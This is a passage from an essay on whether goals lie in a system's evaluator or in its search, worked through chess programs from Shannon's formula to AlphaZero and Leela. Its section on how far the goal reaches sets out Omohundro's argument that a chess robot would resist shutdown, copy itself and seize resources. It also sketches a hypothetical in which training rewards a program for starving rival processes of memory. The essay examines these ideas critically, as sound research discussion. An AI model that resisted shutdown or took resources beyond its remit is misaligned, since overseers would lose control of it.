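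Recognizing finished positions early can help too. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985) tested one program with two evaluators. Deeper search made play worse when the evaluator recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognized them at various levels. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) tied the problem to three conditions: many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluator with few distinct scores. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarizes the 2010 paper as finding that the problem was not widespread in real games, but that some parts of chess could exhibit it.

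Pathological trees are a problem for the third step of the argument, which holds that a ranker joined to an optimizer steers towards high-scored outcomes. In such a tree, the ranker may score nearly every position correctly and the optimizer may follow minimax perfectly, but searching deeper still makes the program steer less well.

### Where the direction comes from

The program with random scores seems to have a purpose, since it restricts its opponent, keeps its own options open and wins. Its scores for unfinished positions are random, so this apparent purpose must come from something else.

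Some of it comes from the finished positions, the only ones whose scores have anything to do with winning. Without those scores, the program could not recognize a checkmate. But the control program had the same checkmate scores and lost every game at five plies, so they are not enough to explain the result. They may still have helped the winner, because a program with more mobility probably gets more chances to give checkmate. The bias towards mobility does not depend on them, since Levene and Fenner's theorem holds when finished positions are given random scores too.

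The structure of the game matters more. In a uniform tree no move leads to more choices than another, so a search over random scores picks every move equally often, however deep it goes. Beal thought Go might come close to this, because the number of legal moves is nearly the same for both players and falls steadily as the board fills up. He expected random scores to help there only if the program also counted captured stones. In chess the number of moves varies widely, and having more usually helps. Smith grants that in some unusual games it probably doesn't.

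Minimax search turns this feature of chess into a choice of move by converting a difference in the number of options into a difference in value. In the forum thread, Álvaro Begué described a tic-tac-toe program with the same tendency. It searches to the end of the game and gives drawn positions random values. It usually opens in the centre, although every opening move leads to a draw with correct play.

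The two exchanges proposed earlier give different results here. Replacing the ranker with its negative should reverse what a system steers towards, but this program will still favour mobility if the checkmate scores stay as they are, because negated random numbers are still random. Changing the choice rule does reverse the bias. If White plays the move with the lowest value in the two-move tree, it chooses B two times in three. The bias towards mobility therefore comes from the optimizer and the game. The ranker contributes only numbers that differ from one another, and if they were all equal, as in the control program, the bias would disappear.

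This result counts against a simple division of labour in which the ranker supplies the direction and the optimizer only the skill, because the optimizer has tendencies of its own. It does not show that rankers have goals. A list of random numbers favours no outcome, and nothing resembling a purpose appears until a search uses the numbers, as the fourth step of the argument would predict. The earlier comparison of the ranker to the address on an envelope can accommodate the optimizer's tendencies: if someone addressed letters by picking addresses at random, most would still go to large towns, because large towns have more addresses.

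Whether the program is goal-directed with respect to mobility is a matter of degree. If A left Black four replies and B left two, the program would switch to favouring B, so its choices respond to the effects of its moves. But it would choose B only two times in three, and it has no representation of mobility. It pursues checkmate much more reliably once its search can reach one.

A more informative ranker reduces this tendency but doesn't remove it. In the queen position discussed earlier, a two-ply program that counted only material had 23 moves tied for best. With a small random term added, it would lean towards those that left Black the fewest replies. Smith concludes from the matches with material that programmers should test a new evaluation term against a random one instead of against zero, because a term that looks useful may help no more than random numbers would. The same caution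 applies to inferring a program's scores from its play. Someone who watched the five-ply program win might reasonably conclude that its evaluator contained a term for mobility, like the one in Shannon's formula, but the evaluator was only a random number generator.

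## AlphaZero: a value network inside a tree search

Unlike Beal and Smith's random numbers, AlphaZero's scores contain a great deal of information about chess, although no programmer put it there. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings, and had it play against itself. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, which still had a hand-written evaluator, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

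AlphaZero has a recognizable ranker and optimizer, but each helped to produce the other. Its ranker also predicts results, whereas Shannon's formula added up things he considered good for White. Both facts are problems for the fourth step of the argument, that the goal belongs to the composite system and not to the ranker.

### Rules, network and search

The rules are ordinary code that lists the legal moves, works out the position after each one, detects when a game is over and scores the result as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

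The network takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

The policy p gives each possible move a probability. The value v is a single number between −1 and +1 that estimates the average result for the player to move. A value of 0.60 could mean 80% wins and 20% losses, or 60% wins and 40% draws. In AlphaZero, the policy and value are two outputs of one network and share most of its calculations. The original AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, and people often use those terms for AlphaZero too.

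The search is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of positions through repeated simulations and spends more of them on promising moves. AlphaZero took its version almost unchanged from an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in detail in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each move a in the tree, the program stores three numbers: N(a), how often simulations have passed through it; Q(a), the average value those simulations returned; and P(a), its *prior*, the probability the policy gave it.

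A simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest total of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a)),

where ΣN is the number of visits to all the moves in that position and c is a constant. The part after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the policy favours and shrinks as a move collects visits, so early simulations mostly follow the policy and later ones mostly follow the averages. In Dwarkesh's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview, the robotics researcher Eric Jang explains why the program needs a bonus at all. With the whole tree available, Q alone would identify the best move. But the program has to estimate Q while it is still building the tree, so it must sometimes try moves that don't look best yet. (Jang has rebuilt AlphaGo himself, and says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing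 now does what once took a DeepMind team and millions.)

When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program runs the network on it once. The policy gives priors for the next moves, and the program passes the value back up the path in the *backup* step. If the game has ended there, the program uses the result given by the rules instead of the network's value. At every move along the path, it adds one to N and recalculates Q as the average of all the values received so far. It reverses the value's sign at alternate levels, so one value function works for both sides, as Shannon's f did in minimax.

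After a set number of simulations, or when time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. This may not be the move with the highest average, since a move with two visits can have a high average by luck. In training games the program instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which gives it more varied games to learn from.

### A move that loses its visits

Suppose White has two moves, A and B, each with a prior of 0.5, and c is 1. Each has been visited once, and the network values the position at 0.60 for White after A and 0.55 after B. A looks slightly better, so the third simulation goes through A to a strong reply by Black, and the network values the resulting position at −0.40 for White. For simplicity, assume that every later simulation through A also returns −0.40 and every one through B returns 0.55.

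| Simulations so far | Visits to A and B | A: average + bonus | B: average + bonus | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95 | 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90 | A |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 0.10 + 0.29 = 0.39 | 0.55 + 0.43 = 0.98 | B |
| 33 | 3 and 30 | −0.07 + 0.72 = 0.65 | 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64 | A |
| 100 | 6 and 94 | −0.23 + 0.71 = 0.48 | 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 | B |

The search occasionally goes back to A, because A's bonus grows while B collects the visits, but each visit to A lowers its average further. After 100 simulations the program plays B. If Black had no strong reply and A had kept returning 0.60, A would have received about 62 of the 100 visits and the program would have played it. The network's initial assessment of the two moves is the same in both cases. The choice changes because the consequences of A change, as the working definition of "goal-directed" requires.

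A minimax search would have lowered A to −0.40 as soon as it found the reply. The average is still −0.23 after 100 simulations because it includes the misleading 0.60. Averaging is slower to react, but it gives less weight to any single mistake. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why a neural network works well in AlphaZero's search. A large network sometimes makes odd errors, and minimax passes the biggest of them up to the move being chosen, while averaging lets many of them cancel out. Minimax has the same weakness in Beal's model of lookahead pathology, where one misjudged position could spoil a whole branch.

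### Training on its own games

After each training game, the program stores three things for every position in it: the position s, the shares of visits π that the search gave to each move, and the final result z from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the value was far from the actual result. The second is large when the policy gave little probability to moves that the search visited often. The third keeps the settings from growing too large. Its c is a different constant from the one in the exploration bonus.

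In chess, the visit shares draw on 800 simulations, so they usually favour much stronger moves than the policy does. The policy learns to approximate those shares in a single step. The next games therefore start from better priors and values, the search improves on these in turn, and its visit shares become a better training target again.

At the start of training, the network's values are about as informative as Beal and Smith's random numbers. Only finished games have meaningful scores. Everything AlphaZero later learns about queens, pawns and king safety comes from those scores, through the games its search plays.

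### What each part can do with less search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on search. The paper is mainly about a different network, which plays chess without search, but its tournament also included three versions of AlphaZero and three of Leela Chess Zero. Every pair of players played 400 games. Each player also attempted 10,000 chess puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the solution.

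| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

These figures are for a program from 2017 and a Leela network that newer designs have overtaken. The ratings have margins of 16 to 25 points and aren't comparable with the CCRL ratings. AlphaZero was also stronger in matches than these ratings suggest, because with a minute per move it could search millions of positions instead of 400.

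Adding 400 simulations to the value-only player raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 Elo points and Leela's by 440. By the usual Elo formula, a player with a 478-point advantage should score about 94% against the weaker one. Yet even without search, Leela's value-only player comes within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading much into comparisons between engines that differ in training and design, but the result fits Shannon's remark about Nim that a better evaluator needs less lookahead.

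The "value-only" player contains the rules of the game and a step that picks the best score, as well as the value network. In the method Ruoss and colleagues describe for their own value-predicting network, the program tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. AlphaZero's value output has to be used in much the same way, because it scores positions and the program has to choose a move. The value-only player is therefore Shannon's one-ply program with a better evaluator. The policy-only player contains less, but it still needs a step that discards illegal moves and selects the most probable legal one.

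All six players are composite systems, and the table compares larger optimizers with smaller ones.

The value-only player shows how far a score can replace lookahead. Shannon's material count put White a pawn ahead just after the queen took the defended pawn on d5. A network trained on games in which such captures lost the queen would probably score that position as terrible for White, without examining any further moves. A one-ply search using those scores would not take the pawn.

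The gap is larger in Go. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with five seconds per move, and its raw network, which plays the most probable move, at 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide range, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Go ratings are on a separate scale from chess ratings, and frequent draws in top-level chess reduce rating differences there, so we can't conclude from the larger gap that search helps more in Go. Even without search, the raw network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors.

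### Whether the value is a belief or a desire

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. Someone who believes a shop is open should drop that belief on finding it shut. But wanting the shop to be open isn't a mistake if it's shut, and the person may look for another one.

By this test, AlphaZero's value is much more like a belief than a desire. If v is 0.60 and the player to move loses, the first term of the loss function is (−1 − 0.60)² = 2.56. Training then lowers v for similar positions, whereas a desire to win would not shrink this way after a defeat.

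A value network trained on self-play can also help predict who will win games between other players. Silver and colleagues trained one Go network on games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played against itself, and another of the same size on games between human amateurs. They tested both on professional games. The mean squared error in predicting the winner was 0.177 for the self-play network and 0.207 for the other. Predicting 50% every time would have given 0.25. A neutral spectator could use such a forecast, and so could someone betting on the weaker player.

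But v isn't purely a prediction, because someone had to decide what a draw is worth before the network could learn an average result. The scoring rule puts a draw midway between a win and a loss, so a position certain to end in a draw has a value of 0, and so does one that leads to a win half the time and a loss half the time. A player who needed a win in the last round to take the prize would prefer the second position, but v doesn't distinguish between them. AlphaGo Zero comes closer to pure prediction, since its games had only winners and losers and its value is a rescaled probability of winning.

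If the network supplies something like a belief, the aim has to come from elsewhere, and the obvious candidate is the scoring of finished games. If a programmer changed only that scoring, giving +1 to the player who got checkmated, and retrained AlphaZero from scratch, it should become an expert at getting checkmated.

After training, though, the aim is no longer in the scoring rule alone. If the programmer reversed the rule only for finished positions in the search and kept the old network, the program would still head for positions that the network associates with winning. It would probably win most of its opponent's pieces and then avoid giving checkmate, because the reversed rule would score that move as a loss. The policy also ranks moves, so if the programmer reversed the values and the finished scores but not the policy, the first simulations would still go to moves that used to win.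 The search would turn away from them only as the reversed averages built up. Reversing AlphaZero's aim therefore takes several changes or a new round of training, whereas Shannon's program needed only one minus sign.

The pursuit of winning does not lie in any single part of AlphaZero. The scoring rule is also a ranker, since it orders the three results completely and transitively, but a tournament official can apply the same rule without favouring anyone. The search procedure turns a forecast and a scoring rule into an attempt to win by sending simulations towards high values and playing the most visited move. Step four still holds, but "the ranker" covers two different jobs, predicting what will happen and settling which results count as better.

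### A ranker made by its own search

The training loop raises a harder problem for step four, which assumes that the ranker exists before an optimizer uses it. AlphaZero's value network learned from games that the composite system played, and its policy learned from the search's visit counts.

AlphaZero's value network estimates the result when AlphaZero's search plays both sides, not the result of perfect play or of a game between two grandmasters. If an endgame is a theoretical win but too difficult for the program to convert, training games will pull its value towards a draw. With a stronger search, the correct value for the same position would be different. Stockfish's programmers also tuned their evaluator on the engine's games, but that evaluator began with human ideas about chess, while AlphaZero's had no content until the combined network and search started playing.

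The policy is even closer to the optimizer, because it learns to imitate the output of a selection procedure. A program that always plays the policy's most probable move is a weaker copy of the player that trained the policy.

Silver and colleagues came close to the second exchange proposed earlier, which replaces the ranker and keeps the optimizer. They trained four networks with different designs on the same two million self-play games and used each in AlphaGo Zero's search. A more modern layer design added over 600 Elo, and combining the policy and value in one network added about 600 more. All four players tried to win, as expected, since their networks had learned from the same results, and they differed only in strength.

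Silver and colleagues also compared AlphaGo Zero with a similar player whose network had learned from human games. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves more accurately (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-play program beat this player within the first 24 hours of its training. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a different strategy from the human one. The fit between ranker and optimizer may also have contributed, because the self-play network had practised on the kinds of positions that its own search tends to reach. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, or rule out that the human-trained player was weaker because its training games came from amateurs.

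It still makes sense to place the goal in the composite and not in the ranker, even though the ranker is a kind of summary of the composite's behaviour. A finished copy of the network, like Shannon's evaluator, can score positions without affecting any game, so it can summarise how the composite pursues a goal without pursuing one itself.

The consistency of the network's scores is still no evidence that the network is an agent, but their accuracy is evidence of how it was produced. Randomly set parameters would almost never predict the results of chess games well, so a network that does must have been shaped by some earlier process. In this case, that process included a system that selected moves in order to win. An inspector who found the network on a disk, with no documentation, could reasonably infer that such a system had existed, but would need other evidence to tell whether one was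 still running.

### How far the goal reaches

AlphaZero steers towards winning on the board. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether a program like this would also steer towards things off the board that would help it win, such as more computing power.

The dispute goes back to Omohundro (2008), who opens his paper on the "basic AI drives" by arguing that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, reasons that an intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, and it will act to prevent it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*,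 reduces this argument to a single conditional.

Omohundro's argument assumes a system that chooses among actions in the world, but AlphaZero chooses only among legal chess moves. Its input records the pieces, whose turn it is, castling rights, repetitions and the move count, and cannot represent a power switch. Being turned off isn't a position, so the network gives it no value and the search can't compare it with anything. Omohundro was talking about sufficiently powerful systems that can model and modify themselves, so AlphaZero doesn't refute him, but it does show that playing chess extremely well is not enough to produce the drives.

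*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes the stronger claim that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so the program cannot, by definition, pursue them outside that space, however much computing power it has. The post accepts that a wider search space would change this, and gives the example of a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants. If someone taught the drone chess, nobody should be surprised when it killed its opponent.

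Participants in an online forum tested this claim against chess and Go programs. One pointed out that these programs had become superhuman and found plans that no human would find, yet nobody had seen one kill other programs running on the same computer to free up resources for itself. The participant thought a theory that couldn't explain this was not very useful. Another added that a chess tree search would never find such a strategy, though a program produced by artificial evolution might.

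A reply described how AlphaZero could learn to do it without any action that refers to other programs:

1. A search tree takes up memory, and the programmer forgets to set a limit or sets it wrongly.
2. In some positions the tree grows so large that the computer runs out of memory.
3. The operating system then shuts down a program to recover some, and may choose a different one from the chess program.
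4. The search now has more memory, examines more positions and wins more often.
5. Training reinforces whatever led to those wins, including a habit of spreading the search widely early in the game.

An evolutionary algorithm playing tic-tac-toe had set a precedent of sorts by learning to create a board so large that its competitors crashed while trying to handle it. The person who replied conceded that in AlphaZero the benefit might look like noise in the values, and that the story would work better in variants where the network directly controls how the tree grows. The first participant answered that everything depended on details of memory management. A programmer relying on general theorems about goals would probably never look at those details, but one who thought of them could cap the program's memory.

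The published design makes the story unlikely for AlphaZero. In training, every search stopped after 800 simulations, so spare memory would not have allowed a deeper one. The same network also played both sides, so extra resources would have helped its opponent about as much. And in matches against other engines, where an advantage of this kind could help it win, the network had stopped learning. A programmer would have to change several of these features before training could reward the habit.

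The case does show that "impossible by definition" is too strong. A search space limits the options that a program compares, but it doesn't limit the effects of running the program, and training can select for effects that no search represented. The program still wouldn't be pursuing those effects. Suppose a modified AlphaZero learned to exhaust the computer's memory, and its owner then moved it to a machine where this shut down no other processes. Like the machine that played the same twenty moves after they had started to lose, the program would keep spreading its search early in every game unless somebody retrained it. The whole training run, including the computer and its operating system as well as the network and the search, is the system that selects by effects on rival processes.

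## Chess networks that play well without search

AlphaZero searches during every game it plays. A network can instead learn from searches that another program ran in advance, and then play without searching. This is the hardest case for cleanly separating the ranker from the optimizer, because the optimizer is the part that looks ahead, and the network's scores now seem to reflect much of what looking ahead would find.

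### A transformer trained on Stockfish's scores

Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to train the searchless network they entered in their tournament alongside AlphaZero and Leela. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years.

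Stockfish normally scores a move as an advantage of c hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted this into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An extra pawn converts to about a 59% chance of winning, and an extra queen to about 96%. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. The researchers treated every forced mate as 100%, however many moves it took.

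The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It receives a position and one possible move, and returns a probability for each of 128 equal bands of win percentage between 0% and 100%. To play, a short program lists the legal moves, runs the network once on each, calculates the average win percentage from each output, and plays the move with the highest average. No part of the player tries out a move and examines the replies.

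In blitz games on Lichess, which last a few minutes, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans. In the researchers' own tournament it reached only 2299, while the Stockfish set-up that had labelled its training data reached 2711. That difference gives Stockfish an expected score of about 91% against the network. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network's two ratings differ because humans tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, because humans and programs rarely play each other, and because programs punish the network's occasional tactical blunders more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks grandmasters, because online ratings are well above over-the-board ones and nobody has tested the networks at slow time limits.

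The network is still a strong player. It solved 95.4% of the 10,000 test puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero did with search. It can't have done this by memorization, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

### Wandering between winning plans

The network's characteristic failure comes when it is winning easily. Several moves then score close to 100%, and the differences between the scores have little to do with which move finishes the game. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may choose the first move of one winning plan and, on the next turn, the first move of another. Either plan would win if the network stuck to it, but switching repeatedly gives it more chances to make a mistake, and it sometimes draws or even loses.

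Ruoss and colleagues show a position from a game between a smaller version of the network, with 9 million parameters, and a human rated 2145. A knight check on h6 would have forced mate in three moves, but the network gave check on d6, which forced mate in five. Training had put both moves in the top band, so by the network's scores the slower mate was not an error. But nothing guaranteed that the network's next move would continue the mate.

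A simplified example shows how much harm switching between plans can do. Suppose a player has two winning plans, each requiring five moves in a row, and tosses a coin every turn to choose which to follow. If switching loses all progress, the player will need 2⁵ − 1 = 31 moves on average to finish either plan. With a 1% risk of throwing the game away on each move, the total risk is about 5% over five moves and 27% over 31. Real plans overlap, so switching probably does less harm in practice.

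The researchers addressed this by having the otherwise searchless player rely on Stockfish's search in won positions. When the five best moves all scored above 99%, and Stockfish also rated them that highly, the player chose whichever of them Stockfish ranked first. Stockfish's search can distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five.

This failure qualifies Shannon's remark about Nim, where a player with an exact evaluator needs to look only one ply ahead. Every turn in Nim removes matches, so a player who keeps reaching won positions must eventually win. In chess, pieces can move back and forth. A player with a perfect evaluator for won, drawn and lost positions could keep reaching won positions without getting any closer to mate, until the game ended in a draw by repetition or under the 50-move rule. The transformer can't detect an upcoming repetition because its input leaves out earlier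 positions. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a check that resets a move's score to 50% if it would cause a threefold repetition.

A player can, however, commit to an outcome over several moves without memory or search. If the training labels had given faster mates higher scores, a player with accurate scores would have moved closer to mate every turn while deciding afresh each time. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a similar case. Nigel Short once beat Jan Timman by walking his king up the board in four consecutive moves. A Leela network picked the right move at each step, and it had trained only on games between computers, so it had not copied Short.

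The wandering player's target is a high predicted chance of winning after its next move. A player that has a 99% chance now and 99% next turn has lost nothing by that measure, even if it never delivers checkmate. The program with the six-ply horizon had a similar problem, since its target was a high score six plies ahead.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that chooses good moves without search might have learned a huge collection of rules of thumb, or it might work out future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) presented the first evidence for internal look-ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela's policy network without tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

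In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then mates on h4. If the network chose the knight move purely from how the current position looked, there would be no obvious reason for h4 to matter much. The researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the solution worked less well. Using a technique called *activation patching*, they then copied the activations for a single square from the second run into the first and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

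In one of the later layers, patching the square where the third ply would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 across the puzzles, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the unrelated squares cut them by only 0.55, enough to turn 50% into about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third ply's square back to the first ply's. Setting one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A small model they trained on the activations identified the third ply with 92% accuracy.

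"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" does not claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position. It tested about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because Leela's network solved them and a weaker network did not. This selection favoured sacrifices, where the opponent takes the piece that has just moved, and the effects taken as evidence of look-ahead were weaker in other puzzles.

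*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles. The fifth ply affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, and the seventh seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. In positions with two good continuations, disrupting a later move in one often made the network more likely to choose the other, so it seems to compare lines of play.

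But the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, though the activations did contain some information about them. This gap matters because minimax depends on finding the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to need much work. Cruz concludes that we can't tell from the evidence whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

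### Rival moves and a missed mate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed the calculation through a whole Leela network by breaking its layers down into simpler features, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". They switched features off to find which ones affected a given move, and compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two highest-ranked moves. On average, the two sets shared 7% of their combined features, and 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move. They conclude that the network evaluates rival moves in parallel.

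This separation resembles an optimizer comparing options, but it follows partly from the network's design. The network calculates a move's score from the final activations on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, so two different moves would tend to depend on different features even in a network that only matched patterns.

One of their positions shows how this evaluation can go wrong. White's queen can take a pawn on h7 with immediate checkmate. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7, so a player using its top choice would have missed the mate. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate but affects how secure White's position looks. When they removed the pawn, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn there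 but switching off the feature that detects it had almost the same effect.

Such lapses are rare. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same network on 20,000 mates in one, and it solved 99.9% of them. But Beal and Smith's control program, which scored every unfinished position as zero, would have solved all of them, because it applied the rules of chess to the position after each legal move. The network doesn't do this, so it can only estimate whether a move gives mate.

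### Correct moves that later layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead can work inside the network without determining the move. They applied the network's final output step to the activations at each earlier layer to see which move it would have chosen there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output didn't. Nearly half of these solutions ended in checkmate. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they found the same but somewhat weaker signs of look-ahead.

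The discarded moves were mostly checks, captures and sacrifices, and in 68% of cases the network replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they altered the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved, so caution sometimes helps.

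Leela's training targets don't seem to be at fault. When the researchers ran these puzzles through the search that produces the targets, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move.

Leela's network also has a value output, and in 97% of these puzzles it scored the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's choice. In those puzzles, the two outputs rank the two moves in opposite orders. A program that plays the most probable move will miss the solution, while one that tries moves and compares their values will at least rank the solution above the policy's choice. There is no fact about which of the two moves the network as a whole favours until a programmer decides which output to use. This supports the fourth step of the argument, that the goal belongs to the composite system, even though the network contains far more look-ahead than Shannon's evaluator.

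### How much search training can compress

Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns to predict the visit counts of a tree search in a single forward pass. In the runs that *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes, the search examined 600 positions per move. The network reached a rating of 2374 using only its policy, compared with 2299 for the Stockfish-trained transformer on the same scale. It reached 2466 when a program compared the network's values for the positions after every legal move.

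This compression is incomplete. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often a Leela network found forced mates of different lengths with no search:

| Moves to mate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A program that searched every line to nine plies would find all of these mates, given enough time. The network does the same amount of calculation in every position, so it can't spend longer on a hard one. Adding layers doesn't seem to help indefinitely. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers, and puzzle accuracy peaked at 16 layers and fell slightly at 32.

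Explicit search still adds a great deal of playing strength. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had a rating of 1658 using only its policy and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains shrink as the search grows, and the last tenfold increase added 137 points.

Compressed search also depends on familiar positions. The 9-million-parameter transformer had a rating of 2054 against other programs at ordinary chess but only 1539 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting pieces. Minimax works the same way from any starting position, although its evaluator may be less accurate in unfamiliar ones.

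Miłosz and colleagues point out that a search's visits are an imperfect guide for a player that doesn't search, because they show which moves deserved examination rather than which single move to play. The training positions also come from games between stronger players that did search. To correct for this, the researchers trained the network further on its own searchless games, which improved its puzzle accuracy by about a percentage point and its rating by no more than 17 points. Another version, trained only on puzzles, solved more of them than any other but lost about 260 rating points, so playing well evidently takes more than finding forced wins.

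In some positions the network does better than a search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, a defence that the opponent can't break down. Their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 93% and rated a draw the most likely result. Stockfish, Leela's opponent, examined 11 billion positions and still scored Leela as losing by the equivalent of seven pawns. So the scores a network learns aren't simply a weaker version of what a search would produce.

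### What remains outside the network

The definition of a ranker covers only what it outputs, so a ranker can contain search. Unlike Shannon's formula, Leela's network does contain search, if "search" includes partial look-ahead. The boundary between ranker and optimizer therefore depends on what the network has learned in training as well as on how programmers connected the parts.

A network can also learn to do some of the optimizer's other work. Ruoss and colleagues trained one to predict Stockfish's chosen move directly. It picked a legal move at least 99.5% of the time without being given a list of legal moves. A network like this produces the options, looks ahead to some extent and ranks the results.

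Something outside the network must still pick the move, and in many positions the way it picks matters. Miłosz and colleagues describe an endgame with 24 legal moves, only one of which is mate. The network gives the mate a probability of 69% and a harmless check 27%. A program that takes the most probable move plays the mate, while one that picks moves at random in proportion to their probabilities misses it almost a third of the time. But this reply would weaken if further training raised the mate's probability to nearly 100%, because both programs would then almost always play it. Little would be left outside the network except passing its answer to the board, which is where Karnofsky drew the line between a tool and an agent.

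If the Stockfish-trained player chose the move with the lowest win percentage, it would give away its queen at the first opportunity, because its training data included scores for bad moves as well as good ones. In a minimax program, negating the scores and taking the lowest value produced two different losing players. Here they produce the same one, because Stockfish did the look-ahead before training, with both sides trying to win, and negating the network's scores doesn't change that. A programmer who wanted a player that could force a reluctant opponent to give checkmate would need new labels and a new training run.

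A policy is probably even harder to use for losing. Tree search gives almost no visits to bad moves, whether they lose a pawn or a queen, so the policy's ranking of bad moves contains little information. A player that always chose the least probable move would play terribly, but it might not lose as efficiently as one that used Stockfish's scores. The second step of the argument, that the same scores can serve opposite goals, is therefore weaker for a policy than for an evaluator.

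By the working definition, the complete searchless players are goal-directed in most positions. In another of Monroe and Chalmers's examples, Black can trap a white rook by advancing a pawn, and the network gives this move a probability of 37%. If one of White's pawns is removed, the rook can escape, and the probability drops to 5%. The network's choice changes when the move's effects change, although the network does not search through those effects during the game.

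The fourth step partly holds, because the network, if used only to annotate old games, would still look ahead without affecting any game in progress. But the step is much less reassuring than it was for Shannon's evaluator, which needed a whole search program around it to play tolerable chess. Anyone with a copy of Leela's policy network can turn it into a master-strength opponent by adding a few lines of code that play its most probable legal move.

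## Best-of-n sampling against a reward model or verifier

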